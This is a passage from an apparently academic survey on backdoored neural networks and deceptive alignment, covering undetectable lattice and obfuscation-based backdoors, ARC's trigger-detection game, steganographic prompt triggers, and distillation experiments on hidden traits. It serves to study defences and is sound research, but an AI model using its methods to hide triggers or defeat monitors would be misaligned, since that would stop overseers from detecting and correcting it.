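Bogdanov and colleagues tried the construction on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. They trained a network to produce embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar pictures. Its frozen first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple linear classifier using the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for a purely linear model, so the network still learned something useful under the three conditions. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% after they made the pictures greyer to leave room for adding a scaled-up z. In one example, the embeddings of a boot and its visibly altered version were much closer than those of two ordinary boots.

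The team left the exact statistical distance for this network to future work, but it can't be very small, because 784 is only about three times 256. If half of the networks are backdoored, the sum-of-squares test would correctly identify a backdoored first layer of that size about 58% of the time. The demonstration shows that the backdoor works and that the network can still learn, but not that the backdoor is well hidden at this scale.

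A separate experiment tested how hard the key is to find in a single layer with d = 100. With m = 10, the planted vector gave an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best result from three general-purpose algorithms was 0.03. With m = 30, the lengths were 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.13. This suggests a strength of around a billion, far more than the theorem guarantees. A standard normality test also found nothing unusual in any row of a backdoored matrix with m = 30.

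These backdoors are stronger than those the statistical theorem covers. At m = 10, the expected number of ±1 vectors that a clean matrix sends that close to zero is below 10⁻⁵⁰. An inspector with unlimited time could therefore search for such a vector and, on finding one, conclude that the matrix was almost certainly backdoored. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test would succeed, but they haven't proved it.

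They also tried LLL, a lattice algorithm from 1982, which will recover the planted vector if the attacker makes Az too small. They ran it only up to d = 50 and expect rounding errors to defeat it beyond that. Their evidence on this point is fairly weak, because an inspector can use more precise arithmetic and they didn't test the stronger lattice algorithms that cryptanalysts now have.

### Clean networks contain the same collisions

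Where the statistical theorem applies, every backdoored matrix has a vector z that it sends almost to zero. If the clean and backdoored distributions are within ε of each other, a clean matrix must also have such a vector with probability at least 1 − ε. An honest trainer therefore produces a network with the same kind of collisions for every input, but doesn't know where they are. The attacker differs from everyone else only in knowing z, and the weights contain almost no evidence of whether anyone knows it.

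This makes static detection an odd goal here, because "backdoored" describes how someone made the network, not what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could also put this to benign use by keeping z as proof of having made the network. Anyone could check the claim by running the network on z and on a list of zeros and comparing the outputs.

Statistically undetectable backdoors are less of a problem for tail-risk estimation than their name might suggest. The probability that a network fails on a fixed input distribution D depends only on its weights, so if clean and backdoored networks have nearly the same distribution of weights, they also have nearly the same distribution of failure probabilities. A perfect estimator would therefore produce nearly the same distribution of estimates for both groups. The threshold argument against the Alignment Research Center requires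 backdoored networks to be more likely to fail on D than clean ones, which isn't the case here. With random Fourier features, the backdoor is hidden computationally, so the two groups could differ in failure probability without any efficient estimator being able to detect the difference.

A statistically hidden backdoor is dangerous because the inputs can change. Once the key-holder starts sending triggers, the inputs no longer come from the distribution D that the estimator was given, and they depend on a secret that the weights don't reveal. Deceptive alignment is different if the model has to recognise its own cue to defect, because that ability must be in its weights. If deceptive and benign models had nearly the same distribution of weights, the supposedly benign models would defect about as often when given the same inputs.

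### What the theorems assume, and whether the assumptions still hold

The lattice assumption supports a different part of the argument in each of the two main constructions.

| Construction | Who can't detect the backdoor | What the hiding assumes | What gives the key-holder an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | Efficient observers | Worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | No advantage proved; outsiders can do better |
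| Random ReLU features | Efficient observers | The planted clique conjecture | No advantage proved |
| Compressing first layer | Anyone, except for an edge of about √(m/d) | Nothing unproved | Worst-case lattice problems are hard |

If the lattice problems turned out to be easy to solve, the proof that the Fourier backdoor is hidden would fail. The backdoor in the compressing layer would stay hidden, but outsiders might be able to find collisions in both clean and backdoored networks.

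The quantum attack that Anthropic announced in November 2026 doesn't have this effect, because it applies to structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern lets a few short lists of numbers generate all the vectors by shifting and changing signs. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that the main structured problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is too slow to be practical. Both backdoor papers assume that no efficient algorithm works for every lattice, including those with no pattern to exploit. That can be true even if problems on structured lattices are easy.

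CIRG, the group of cryptographers who reviewed the findings, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems built from unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on those built from either structured or unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind the unstructured systems. The November results therefore do not weaken either paper's assumptions and, if anything, make them slightly more credible.

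A more direct threat came in August 2026, when *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) claimed an efficient quantum method that would also solve general lattice problems. If correct, it would remove the basis for hiding the Fourier backdoor and for the key-holder's advantage in the compressing layer. But the first draft had an error in a central lemma, and another preprint claims to prove that the algorithm can't work, an objection Simon was still evaluating as of 17 August. A correct algorithm would leave no proof that the hidden direction is hard to find, but it would not give an inspector with an ordinary computer a way to find it.

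## Proofs that a trigger can be recognised when it arrives

The white-box constructions hide a backdoor from someone who has only the weights, but a defender at runtime also has the suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues model runtime detection as a game between an attacker and a defender, and ask for which kinds of function the defender can win.

### The game

The game takes place within a class of functions F, such as all the networks with a given architecture. Each function takes a string of n bits and outputs 0 or 1. (A model with longer outputs fits if you read its output one bit at a time.) Play proceeds as follows:

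1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger t.
3. The attacker sees t and chooses a backdoored function g from F. The outputs of f and g must differ on t, but the two functions may disagree on at most a fraction ε of the inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or g with the trigger t.
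5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The number ε is the attacker's tolerance. If it is 10⁻⁵, g can differ from f on at most one input in 100,000. The defender can read the whole description of the function it receives and draw any number of samples from D, but it never sees the other function, so it can't compare the two. Guessing wins half the time, and a class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

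In the comparison with deceptive alignment, f is the well-behaved model, which nobody would choose maliciously. The Alignment Research Center still lets the attacker choose both f and D, to avoid assuming much about what a well-behaved model looks like. Other runtime defences, such as those in the lecture notes *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), correct the network's answer instead of flagging the input. They need the model to be smooth or the data to have a known structure.

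### Why the trigger has to be random

The attacker controls everything except the trigger. A class of locks shows why this exception is necessary. Each lock is a function that outputs 1 on a single n-bit code and 0 on every other input, and all inputs are equally likely.

If the attacker could pick the trigger, it could choose a random code t, then use the lock that opens on t as the original function and a lock with another random code as the backdoored one. These locks disagree on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs, one of which is t. Whichever function the coin flip selects, the defender receives a lock with a random code and an unrelated random input, so no method can do better than guessing, even with unlimited computing power.

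The attacker wins here by removing a special case from the original function. The actual rules prevent this because the attacker must choose f before anyone knows t. A random trigger will almost never open f, so f outputs 0 on it. The backdoored function must then output 1 on t, so it is the lock that opens on t. The defender can reject whenever the output is 1, and will wrongly reject a clean lock on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

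The same problem arises in any class that contains pairs of nearly identical functions. Neither function in such a pair is inherently the original. The random trigger breaks this symmetry because it is drawn after the attacker chooses f and before the attacker chooses g.

### How the complexity of the class limits the defender

The defender's chances depend on how varied the functions in the class are. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. The class of locks has VC dimension 1, because no lock opens on two inputs. Straight lines that divide a plane into a 0 side and a 1 side have VC dimension 3. The VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of weights. A class with a higher VC dimension takes more random examples to learn.

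Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension d and a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The confidence therefore approaches certainty exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d. Their full proof gives explicit constants. Some method always wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and some attacker can always hold the defender to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, unless guessing does better. If d is 1,000 and ε is 10⁻⁵, the best possible confidence is between 85% and 99.5%.

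In this result, the attacker's strategy is to take 1,000 inputs that the class shatters, give 999 of them probability 10⁻⁵ each, and put the remaining 99% of the probability on the last one. The original function assigns random labels to the 999 rare inputs. When the trigger is one of these, the attacker flips only its label. Because the labels are random, the defender can't tell whether one has been flipped and can only guess. The trigger is a rare input about 1% of the time, and the defender loses half of those rounds.

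### Retraining and taking a vote

If the defender knew what f would output on the input it has received, it could win by accepting when the function it received gives the same output and rejecting otherwise. It doesn't have f, but it can train an approximation by drawing samples from D, labelling them with the function it received, and training a new function on the results. If the received function is g but none of the samples falls where f and g disagree, every label is the one f would have given, so the new function will tend to behave like f.

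The number of samples has to be a compromise, because more samples reduce the learning error but make it likelier that some come from the altered region. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 samples, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them does. An algorithm that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 can learn a class of VC dimension 1,000 from 10,000 samples and get at most about 10% of new inputs wrong.

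The defender can largely eliminate the problem of bad samples by repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote. If it trains 100 functions on independent sets of 10,000 samples, the chance that a quarter or more of the sets include a point from the altered region is below one in 10,000.

Voting doesn't reliably fix the learning error, because all 100 functions may get the same input wrong. Even so, if each training set has about m samples, the defender wrongly rejects a clean function at most 2d/m of the time and misses a trigger at most 4d/m of the time, plus a tiny amount for bad samples. With 10,000 samples, this guarantees a win rate of only about 70%. The proof uses about 1/(5ε) samples, or 20,000 here, which raises the guarantee to 85%.

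A working monitor would need a much smaller ε, because nearly all inputs to a deployed model are ordinary, whereas half the rounds in the game involve a trigger. With 20,000 samples, the bound allows false alarms on up to 10% of ordinary inputs. If ε were 10⁻⁷, the defender could use 2 million samples and the bound would fall to 0.1%, which could still mean 1,000 false alarms per million inputs. A good learning algorithm may do far better than these upper limits.

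The Alignment Research Center argues that a deceptive model's ε would be small enough for the voting defence to work. If the model disagreed with a well-behaved one on much more than 1/d of its inputs, the disagreements would come up often during training, and training would remove them. This assumes that developers increase training data in proportion to the number of weights. VC dimension is also known to overestimate how many samples a neural network needs, but if networks can learn from fewer, the voting defence benefits too.

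The voting proof needs a random trigger only to limit the learning error, because that limit covers only typical inputs from D. The limit on bad samples holds for any trigger. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an exception in f that a modest sample is unlikely to reveal. With the locks, for instance, retraining would usually produce a function that outputs 0 everywhere. If the attacker had removed the code t from the original lock, the retrained and backdoored functions would both output 0 on t, and the defender would accept.

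### Sampling a similar function

Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence without retraining. The defender picks a random function h from the class, with probability proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m · dist(h, f′)),

where f′ is the function it received, P is a prior distribution over the class, and dist is the fraction of inputs from D on which two functions disagree. This is called a Boltzmann distribution. Functions similar to f′ are likelier, and a larger m concentrates the choice more tightly around it. The defender rejects if h and f′ disagree on the input it was given.

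This works because f and g are so similar that sampling around either gives similar results. Replacing f with g changes the probability of picking any particular h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), or about 7.4 if m is 1/ε. So if functions sampled around f nearly always agree with f on the trigger, functions sampled around g will nearly always agree with f there too. With a suitable prior, the defender wins with probability at least 1 − O(dε log(1/(dε))), which is only a logarithmic factor worse than the voting guarantee.

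The defender needs just one sample instead of many retrained functions, and could perhaps approximate that sample by randomly perturbing the network's existing weights. Christiano and colleagues think this variant is more promising for real backdoors. Because it doesn't favour f over its neighbours, it might also detect odd behaviour already present in f, although they haven't proved that it would.

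### Defences that run in a reasonable time

The exact version of the voting defence takes exponential time because the 1994 learning algorithm does. An efficient defence must run in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, but it only has to work when ε is less than 1/p(n, 1/δ) for some polynomial p.

The voting defence can be made efficient by using an efficient learning algorithm to retrain its functions. Such an algorithm exists if the class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct"). This means that some polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to produce a function that is very likely to be nearly right, whatever the distribution and whichever function in the class it has to learn. For 99% confidence, the proof requires 922 retrained functions.

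The converse is false, at least when programs can consult a random oracle, a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2ⁿ functions whose outputs are all independent random bits. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions from examples. But any two of them disagree on about half of their inputs, so the attacker can't find a g close enough to f, and the defender wins by always accepting. They conjecture that efficiently computable functions that only look random would also work, which would remove the need for the oracle.

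The defender wins here only because the attacker has no permitted way to plant a backdoor. The class is therefore modified so that each function can also have one exception, stored openly in its description. The attacker can now plant a backdoor, and learning the function is still infeasible, but the defender can read the exception and check whether the input matches it.

Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. It is not known whether one exists for circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with n. These circuits are known to be hard to learn if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard, so an efficient defence for them would be a much more natural example of defence being easier than learning.

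### Small decision trees

A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, branches left or right on the result, and outputs 0 or 1 when it reaches a leaf. Christiano and colleagues show that trees with polynomially many leaves, even those with long branches, have a very fast defence if all inputs are equally likely. The defender runs the tree once on the suspicious input, counts how many different bits the tree tests on the way to the leaf, and rejects the input if the count is too high.

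For trees with at most 1,000 leaves, a target confidence of 99%, and ε below 10⁻¹⁰, the defender rejects an input if its path through the tree tests 17 or more bits. A random input reaches any given leaf at that depth or deeper with probability at most 2⁻¹⁷, or about one in 131,000. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so the defender raises a false alarm on a clean tree less than 1% of the time.

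The defence catches triggers for a similar reason. Since the trigger is random, the original tree will almost always test 16 or fewer bits on it. If the backdoored tree did too, at most 32 bits would determine both paths, and the two trees would disagree on every input that matched the trigger on those bits. Such inputs make up at least 2⁻³² of all inputs, or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is more than the attacker's tolerance. The backdoored tree must therefore test more than 16 bits on the trigger, so the defender rejects it.

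Learning algorithms already provided an efficient defence for small trees. Nobody seems to know whether an efficient algorithm can learn these trees from random examples alone, but one can if it can choose the inputs and get the tree's outputs on them. A defender who has the tree can compute those outputs. Counting the bits is much faster because it evaluates the tree only once, whereas the learning algorithms need many examples.

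The defence for decision trees examines how the tree computed its answer, an approach Christiano and colleagues call a mechanistic defence. A simple version for logical formulas would check whether any gate (a basic operation such as AND or OR) receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It has a backdoor on just one of its 2ⁿ inputs, but every gate receives each possible combination on at least one in eight inputs. Simplifying the formula reveals the backdoor as a part that outputs 1 only when n − 1 particular bits are all 1. A mechanistic defence may therefore have to rewrite a program before inspecting it.

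### Whether the defences would work on a deceptive model

The Alignment Research Center doubts that the voting defence would carry over to deceptive alignment, mainly because a deceptive model's trigger would come from its own reasoning rather than a random draw. Such a trigger may have almost no chance of appearing in D, and the voting proof doesn't cover how retrained models behave on inputs like that. The retrained models might disagree with a well-behaved model on a newspaper from 2032 because they had never seen anything similar.

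Triggers that arise in ordinary training can also follow a pattern in the data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless chat and code with undisclosed security flaws. Models trained on up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard test questions. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. This trigger worked because the prompt resembled the insecure examples, though the researchers hadn't planted it. This suggests that training again on the same data could produce the same trigger, and the reported rates are averages over three separate training runs. The result isn't evidence of deceptive alignment, because the models weren't necessarily reasoning about whether they were in training.

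The voting defence would train on the suspicious model's outputs, not its original data. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Experiments with language models show that distillation often fails to pass on a backdoor with a rare trigger. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six existing backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. The triggers worked 10% to 93% of the time on the teachers but less than 6% of the time on students distilled with clean data. When they instead built triggers from words that were common individually but rarely appeared together, the triggers worked up to about 60% of the time on students.

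Those students learned from the teacher's full output probabilities, which contain more information than the defender's 0-or-1 labels. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared training on full probabilities with training only on text sampled from the teacher, using a backdoor that makes a model refuse requests and a similar trigger of common words. Students trained on full probabilities refused up to 85.5% of triggered requests, while those trained on sampled text refused about 1%, hardly more than before distillation. This may be because each trigger word slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities even when the others are absent. The voting defence is closer to training on sampled text, so these results are encouraging for it.

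Hidden traits that aren't confined to a rare trigger are harder to get rid of. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) studied 14 language models that had traits such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and had been trained not to admit them. They distilled each model into the ordinary model it came from. Under the most direct questioning, the students revealed the trait 65% of the time on average, compared with 22% for the teachers. In a separate test that used only sampled text, removing every example that visibly showed the trait made no significant difference. The rate was 18% for a smaller student with a different base model. These figures measure what the students revealed, which may not match how they would act.

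A deceptive model might resemble either case. It would behave well on ordinary inputs, like a model with a backdoor, but the goal behind its behaviour would always be present and might leave traces in everything it wrote. A defender would probably do better to retrain from an unrelated base model. Retraining wouldn't fully address ARC's concern that a new model trained from scratch could become deceptive for the same reasons as the old one.

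The Boltzmann and voting defences both replace a suspicious function with a similar but more typical one, which is a form of regularisation. This helps if the backdoor is a strange addition to an otherwise normal function. The Alignment Research Center worries that deception may not be such an addition, because planning towards a goal is a general strategy that regularisation might favour. If most of the functions similar to a deceptive model were also deceptive, a function sampled by the Boltzmann defence would probably agree with the model on the trigger, and the defender would accept the input.

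Mechanistic defences seem more promising for recognising a trigger when it arrives. The part of a model that detects that training is over should be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs, regardless of how that part arose. However, the main worked example so far is counting bits in a decision tree.

### Other limits on the attacker

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) analyses a game in which the distribution is fixed but the attacker may choose particular inputs. It finds a defence for every task of bounded VC dimension, so defence can be possible even when the trigger isn't random. Neither this game nor the random-trigger game is simply a harder version of the other, because here the attacker can choose inputs but no longer controls the distribution.

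*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. If the defender knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers as the attacker used, it can run the same procedure to obtain a function that recognises new triggers about as well as the backdoored model does. If the rule for recognising triggers is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either. This setting is closer to ordinary training than a game in which the attacker writes the function directly. But the defence requires labelled examples of triggers, which nobody would have for a deceptive model that had not yet defected.

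The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests several other versions of the game. The attacker could choose the trigger as long as it met some condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or the attacker's own computation could be limited. The original function could come from training on a dataset. ARC also proposes letting the defender see the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for watching the model train.

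## Proofs that obfuscation can defeat runtime detection

The defences that work for learnable functions and small decision trees do not extend to programs in general. Christiano and colleagues prove that if the attacker may use any Boolean circuit of polynomial size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger. A Boolean circuit is a program made of AND, OR and NOT gates, and neural networks can compute essentially the same functions. The result is Theorem 5.2 in the Alignment Research Center's announcement and Theorem 5.5 in the paper. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong kind of program scrambling, is possible.

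### Hiding how a program works

Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs are the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which one a rewritten version came from.

Suppose one circuit computes "a AND (b OR c)" and another computes "(a AND b) OR (a AND c)", where a, b and c are input bits. Both output 1 on the inputs 101, 110 and 111, and 0 on the other five. The first has one gate fewer, but adding a gate that does nothing makes them the same size. An obfuscator could print a table of all eight outputs. The table would be identical for both circuits, so nobody could tell from it which circuit was used. With 100 input bits, though, the table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to get the same effect in polynomial time, assuming that several well-studied problems are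 hard.

*Obfuscation* (2026), a technical blog post on vitalik.eth.limo, recounts that cryptographers proved in 2001 that it is impossible, in general, to scramble a program so that it reveals nothing except its outputs. Some programs reveal a secret when their input is a working copy of themselves. Anyone who has the code, scrambled or not, can supply that input, but someone who can only run the program can't.

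Indistinguishability obfuscation therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular secret is hidden. To prove that it hides one, you have to find a second program that behaves identically but doesn't contain the secret, because the obfuscated versions of the two programs must then look alike.

### A random-looking function with one value missing

A pseudorandom function takes a key K and an input x, and its outputs look random to anyone without K. It is puncturable if the owner of K can make a weaker, "punctured" key that works on every input except one chosen input t. To someone who has only the punctured key, the function's value at t still looks random.

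The standard way to build a pseudorandom function uses a generator that stretches a random string into two strings, each as long as the original, that look random and unrelated. For three-bit inputs, the generator first stretches a random string K into K₀ and K₁. It then stretches those into K₀₀, K₀₁, K₁₀ and K₁₁, and stretches those four into eight strings, one for each input. The function's output on 101 is the first bit of K₁₀₁.

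The key punctured at 101 consists of K₀, K₁₁ and K₁₀₀. Its holder can compute the outputs on 000 to 011 from K₀, on 110 and 111 from K₁₁, and on 100 from K₁₀₀. Computing K₁₀₁ would require K₁₀, K₁ or K itself, and nobody can efficiently run the generator backwards to find those. For 128-bit inputs, the punctured key contains only 128 strings. Suitable generators exist if one-way functions do.

### The attack

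The attacker makes all n-bit inputs equally likely and picks a random key K for the pseudorandom function. F(x) is that function's one-bit output on input x under K. The original function f is an obfuscated program that computes F.

Then the trigger t arrives. The attacker punctures K at t and obfuscates this program to get the backdoored function g:

if x = t, output 1 − F(t);

otherwise, compute F(x) with the punctured key.

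The attacker precomputes the bit 1 − F(t) and stores it in the program, which no longer contains K. The attacker also pads the program for f to the same size. Since f and g disagree only on t, the attacker needs a tolerance of just 2⁻ⁿ.

The defender receives either f with a random input or g with t. To show that these look alike, the proof introduces a halfway program h. It is built like g, with the punctured key and a stored bit, but the stored bit is the correct value F(t). The argument then has three steps:

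1. Replace f and a random input with f and t. This changes nothing, because t is itself a random input and the attacker chose f before seeing it.
2. Replace f with h. The two programs have different contents but identical behaviour, so after obfuscation no efficient defender can tell them apart.
3. Replace h with g. Only the stored bit changes. Neither program contains the full key, so a defender has no efficient way to tell the correct bit from the wrong one.

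For the third step, suppose a defender rejects h with probability p and g with probability q. Someone who has the punctured key and a bit, but doesn't know whether the bit is F(t) or a coin flip, could store it in the program, obfuscate the program and run the defender on the result. The defender would reject with probability p if the bit was F(t) and (p + q)/2 if it was a coin flip. A noticeable difference between p and q would therefore help distinguish F(t) from a coin flip, which puncturing rules out.

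If no efficient test has an advantage of more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ against either the obfuscation or the punctured function, the defender wins with probability at most ½ + 1.5 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This bound holds even though the defender can read the whole program, draw as many samples as it has time for and examine the actual trigger.

The attack may not need such a powerful obfuscator. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a private puncturable function might be enough. The punctured key of such a function also hides which input is missing. Cryptographers have built such functions from standard lattice assumptions.

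### Why retraining doesn't save the defender

The voting defence, which retrains many copies of a function on its own outputs and compares them with the original, would beat this attack if the defender had unlimited time. At most 2^1,000,000 circuits can be described in a million bits, so their VC dimension d is at most a million. With 128-bit inputs, ε is 2⁻¹²⁸, and the bound of 15dε puts the defender's chance of losing below 10⁻³¹. The defender could also find the backdoor directly by trying every key until one matched the program on all inputs but one.

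An efficient defender can't do either. Retraining in polynomial time requires an efficient learning algorithm, and no such algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function. If one could predict the function's outputs on new inputs better than chance, the function wouldn't be pseudorandom. The retrained copies therefore wouldn't help the defender predict f(t), no matter how many were combined by voting.

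Obfuscation alone would not defeat the voting defence, because retraining uses only the function's outputs. If f belonged to a class that some efficient algorithm could learn, the defender could ignore the obfuscated code, retrain, and notice that the copies disagreed with g on the trigger. Making f unlearnable isn't enough either. In the earlier example of random functions that store one exception openly, the defender can't learn the function but can read the exception. The attack works because the defender can neither learn the function from its outputs nor find the trigger in its code.

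### Planting a backdoor in any obfuscated network

Kalavasis and colleagues use obfuscation to hide backdoors from static detection in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). Goldwasser and colleagues could hide a backdoor from someone reading the weights, but only for a few special training methods. Kalavasis and colleagues' construction works with any training method, as long as the seller obfuscates every network before releasing it. A seller might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

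An honest seller trains the network, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest seller does the same but adds a backdoor just before obfuscating. In the loan example, the original network processes the most significant digits of the application, and the backdoor checks the least significant digits for a secret seed s and a digital signature on the rest. If both are correct, the network gives the attacker's chosen answer.

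The signature stops customers from making new triggers out of old ones, as in the black-box construction. It can't hide the backdoor here, because the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation applies only to programs that agree on every input, and some inputs always have valid signatures. The seed s solves this problem. The network stores the output of a pseudorandom generator on s, rather than s itself, and compares it with the generator's output on the seed in the application.

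Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the generator's output has 256. No efficient observer can tell the stored output from 256 truly random bits. But there are only 2¹²⁸ seeds for 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a truly random string almost certainly has no matching seed. If a network stored such a string, no input could activate its backdoor. It would behave exactly like the clean network, and obfuscation would make the two look alike. The real backdoored network must therefore look like the clean one too.

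Kalavasis and colleagues explain why the attacker can't replace the pseudorandom generator with just any hard problem. The attacker might, for example, store a logical formula with a solution in the backdoored network and a formula without one in the clean network, since deciding whether a formula has a solution is hard in the worst case. But a formula that is hard for every efficient algorithm at once has to come from a distribution of reliably hard instances. Pseudorandom generators provide such instances on demand, while nobody has proved that random formulas of this kind are hard.

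The theorem assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. It also requires the network's output to change at a limited rate as the input changes, so that converting the network to a circuit and back introduces only a small error.

A runtime defender may be able to catch these triggers by replacing the least significant digits of each application with random ones and running the network again. This would barely change the decision on an ordinary application, if the original network isn't very sensitive to those digits, but it would destroy the seed and signature in a triggered one. The same test fails against the punctured pseudorandom function, because that function's outputs on neighbouring inputs are unrelated anyway.

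### Language models

Text has no insignificant digits in which to hide a signal, so Kalavasis and colleagues define a backdoored language model using steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. The backdoored model contains an honest model and a malicious one. It extracts a hidden message from each prompt and uses the malicious model if the message meets a secret condition, such as containing the right seed. Otherwise, it uses the honest one.

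They assume that a suitable way of hiding messages exists and give only an illustration, in which a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common misspelling stands for 1. A 128-bit seed would then take 128 words. Given such a method, they prove that the backdoor is white-box undetectable among obfuscated models. This version has no signature, so someone who knew the code and saw one triggered prompt could copy the seed into other prompts. Correcting the spelling of every prompt would disable the illustrated trigger, though perhaps not a subtler one.

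Obfuscation can also hide common failures. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon used similar tools in 2021 to construct a model that fits its training data perfectly and gets everything else wrong, but that no efficient observer can tell from a model that generalises well. This is possible only if the observer doesn't know the right answers to new questions. An observer with a working catastrophe detector could expose such a model by testing a few random inputs, provided the model's mistakes counted as catastrophes.

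In all these constructions, the clean program is obfuscated too. A backdoored network can pass for a clean network that has also been obfuscated, but not for one left as it was after training, so a suspicious buyer could refuse to accept any obfuscated network.

### What obfuscation costs

No one can feasibly obfuscate a neural network this way today. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026) puts the running time of the best-founded methods above λ¹⁰, where λ is the security parameter, usually 100 or 120. That is at least 10²⁰ before accounting for the size of the program. The article estimates that an actual run would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

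Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, made one of the slowest stages at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster by replacing repeated encryption with matrix multiplication. Another stage now takes nearly all the running time, and they still describe obfuscation as far from practical. Their method relies on newer and less tested assumptions about lattices. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, acknowledged that the software then available encrypted only a key stored in the program, not the whole circuit.

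The 2026 plans for PSE's *Machina iO*, a project to make obfuscation practical, include handling inputs of 64 bits or more. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains about 16,600 bits.

Local mixing takes less computation, but vitalik.eth.limo's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) calls it a "wild and risky bet". It adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different ones that do the same job. Its designers hope it will withstand years of attacks, as good hash functions have, but they have no proof that breaking it would require solving a known hard problem.

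The 2021 construction relies partly on a problem that a large quantum computer could solve. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say it is an open question whether obfuscation that resists quantum computers exists, because all the lattice-based candidates rest on non-standard assumptions, and researchers have broken many of those assumptions. The theorem against runtime detection is therefore better supported for defenders with ordinary computers than for defenders with quantum computers.

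Obfuscation requires so much computation that these networks are unlikely to appear in practice soon, but this doesn't weaken the theorem. If its assumptions hold, no efficient runtime defence can work on every possible network.

### Whether ordinary training obfuscates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. ARC finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, behaving well except in rare cases that nobody can find by reading the weights. Most trained networks are still largely unintelligible despite years of interpretability research, which tries to reverse-engineer them. ARC concludes that obfuscation is a potential problem for detecting deceptive alignment in practice.

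Under its assumptions, indistinguishability obfuscation defeats every efficient method, including those nobody has thought of, whereas the obscurity of trained networks has defeated the methods people have tried. Informal obfuscation in ordinary software gives some grounds for optimism about understanding these networks. Programmers have long obscured the logic of their programs to stop people from understanding them, but according to vitalik.eth.limo, others regularly undo it. If deliberate obfuscation often fails, the unintended obscurity left by training might be even easier to penetrate.

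However, obfuscated software was originally written by a person, so there is a readable version to recover, while a trained network may never have had one. Simplifying Read's formula with some algebra exposes its backdoor, but nobody knows whether large networks can be simplified in a comparable way.

The other half of the attack seems further from ordinary training because it needs an original function that no efficient algorithm can learn. A trained network is the product of a learning algorithm, and other networks can usually imitate most of its behaviour. On this point, the theorem gives little reason to think that retraining would fail, although the earlier doubt about non-random triggers remains.

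An unreadable network would do more to hinder the mechanistic defences that Christiano and colleagues hope will suit deceptive alignment better. An efficient method for finding the part of the network that recognises the trigger might exist, but it wouldn't protect a defender who hasn't discovered it. Information about how the network was produced could help, since anyone with the attacker's unpunctured key could easily recognise the trigger.

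## Proofs that a backdoor can be removed without being found

A defender who can't recognise triggers may still be able to stop them from working. The methods in this section treat every network as possibly backdoored and every input as a possible trigger, so the defender never has to decide which networks have backdoors or which inputs are triggers.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, which replaces a network's output on x with its average output on many noisy copies of x. Let h be the suspect network, with outputs between −1 and 1. The smoothed network is

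h̃(x) = the average of h(x + t),

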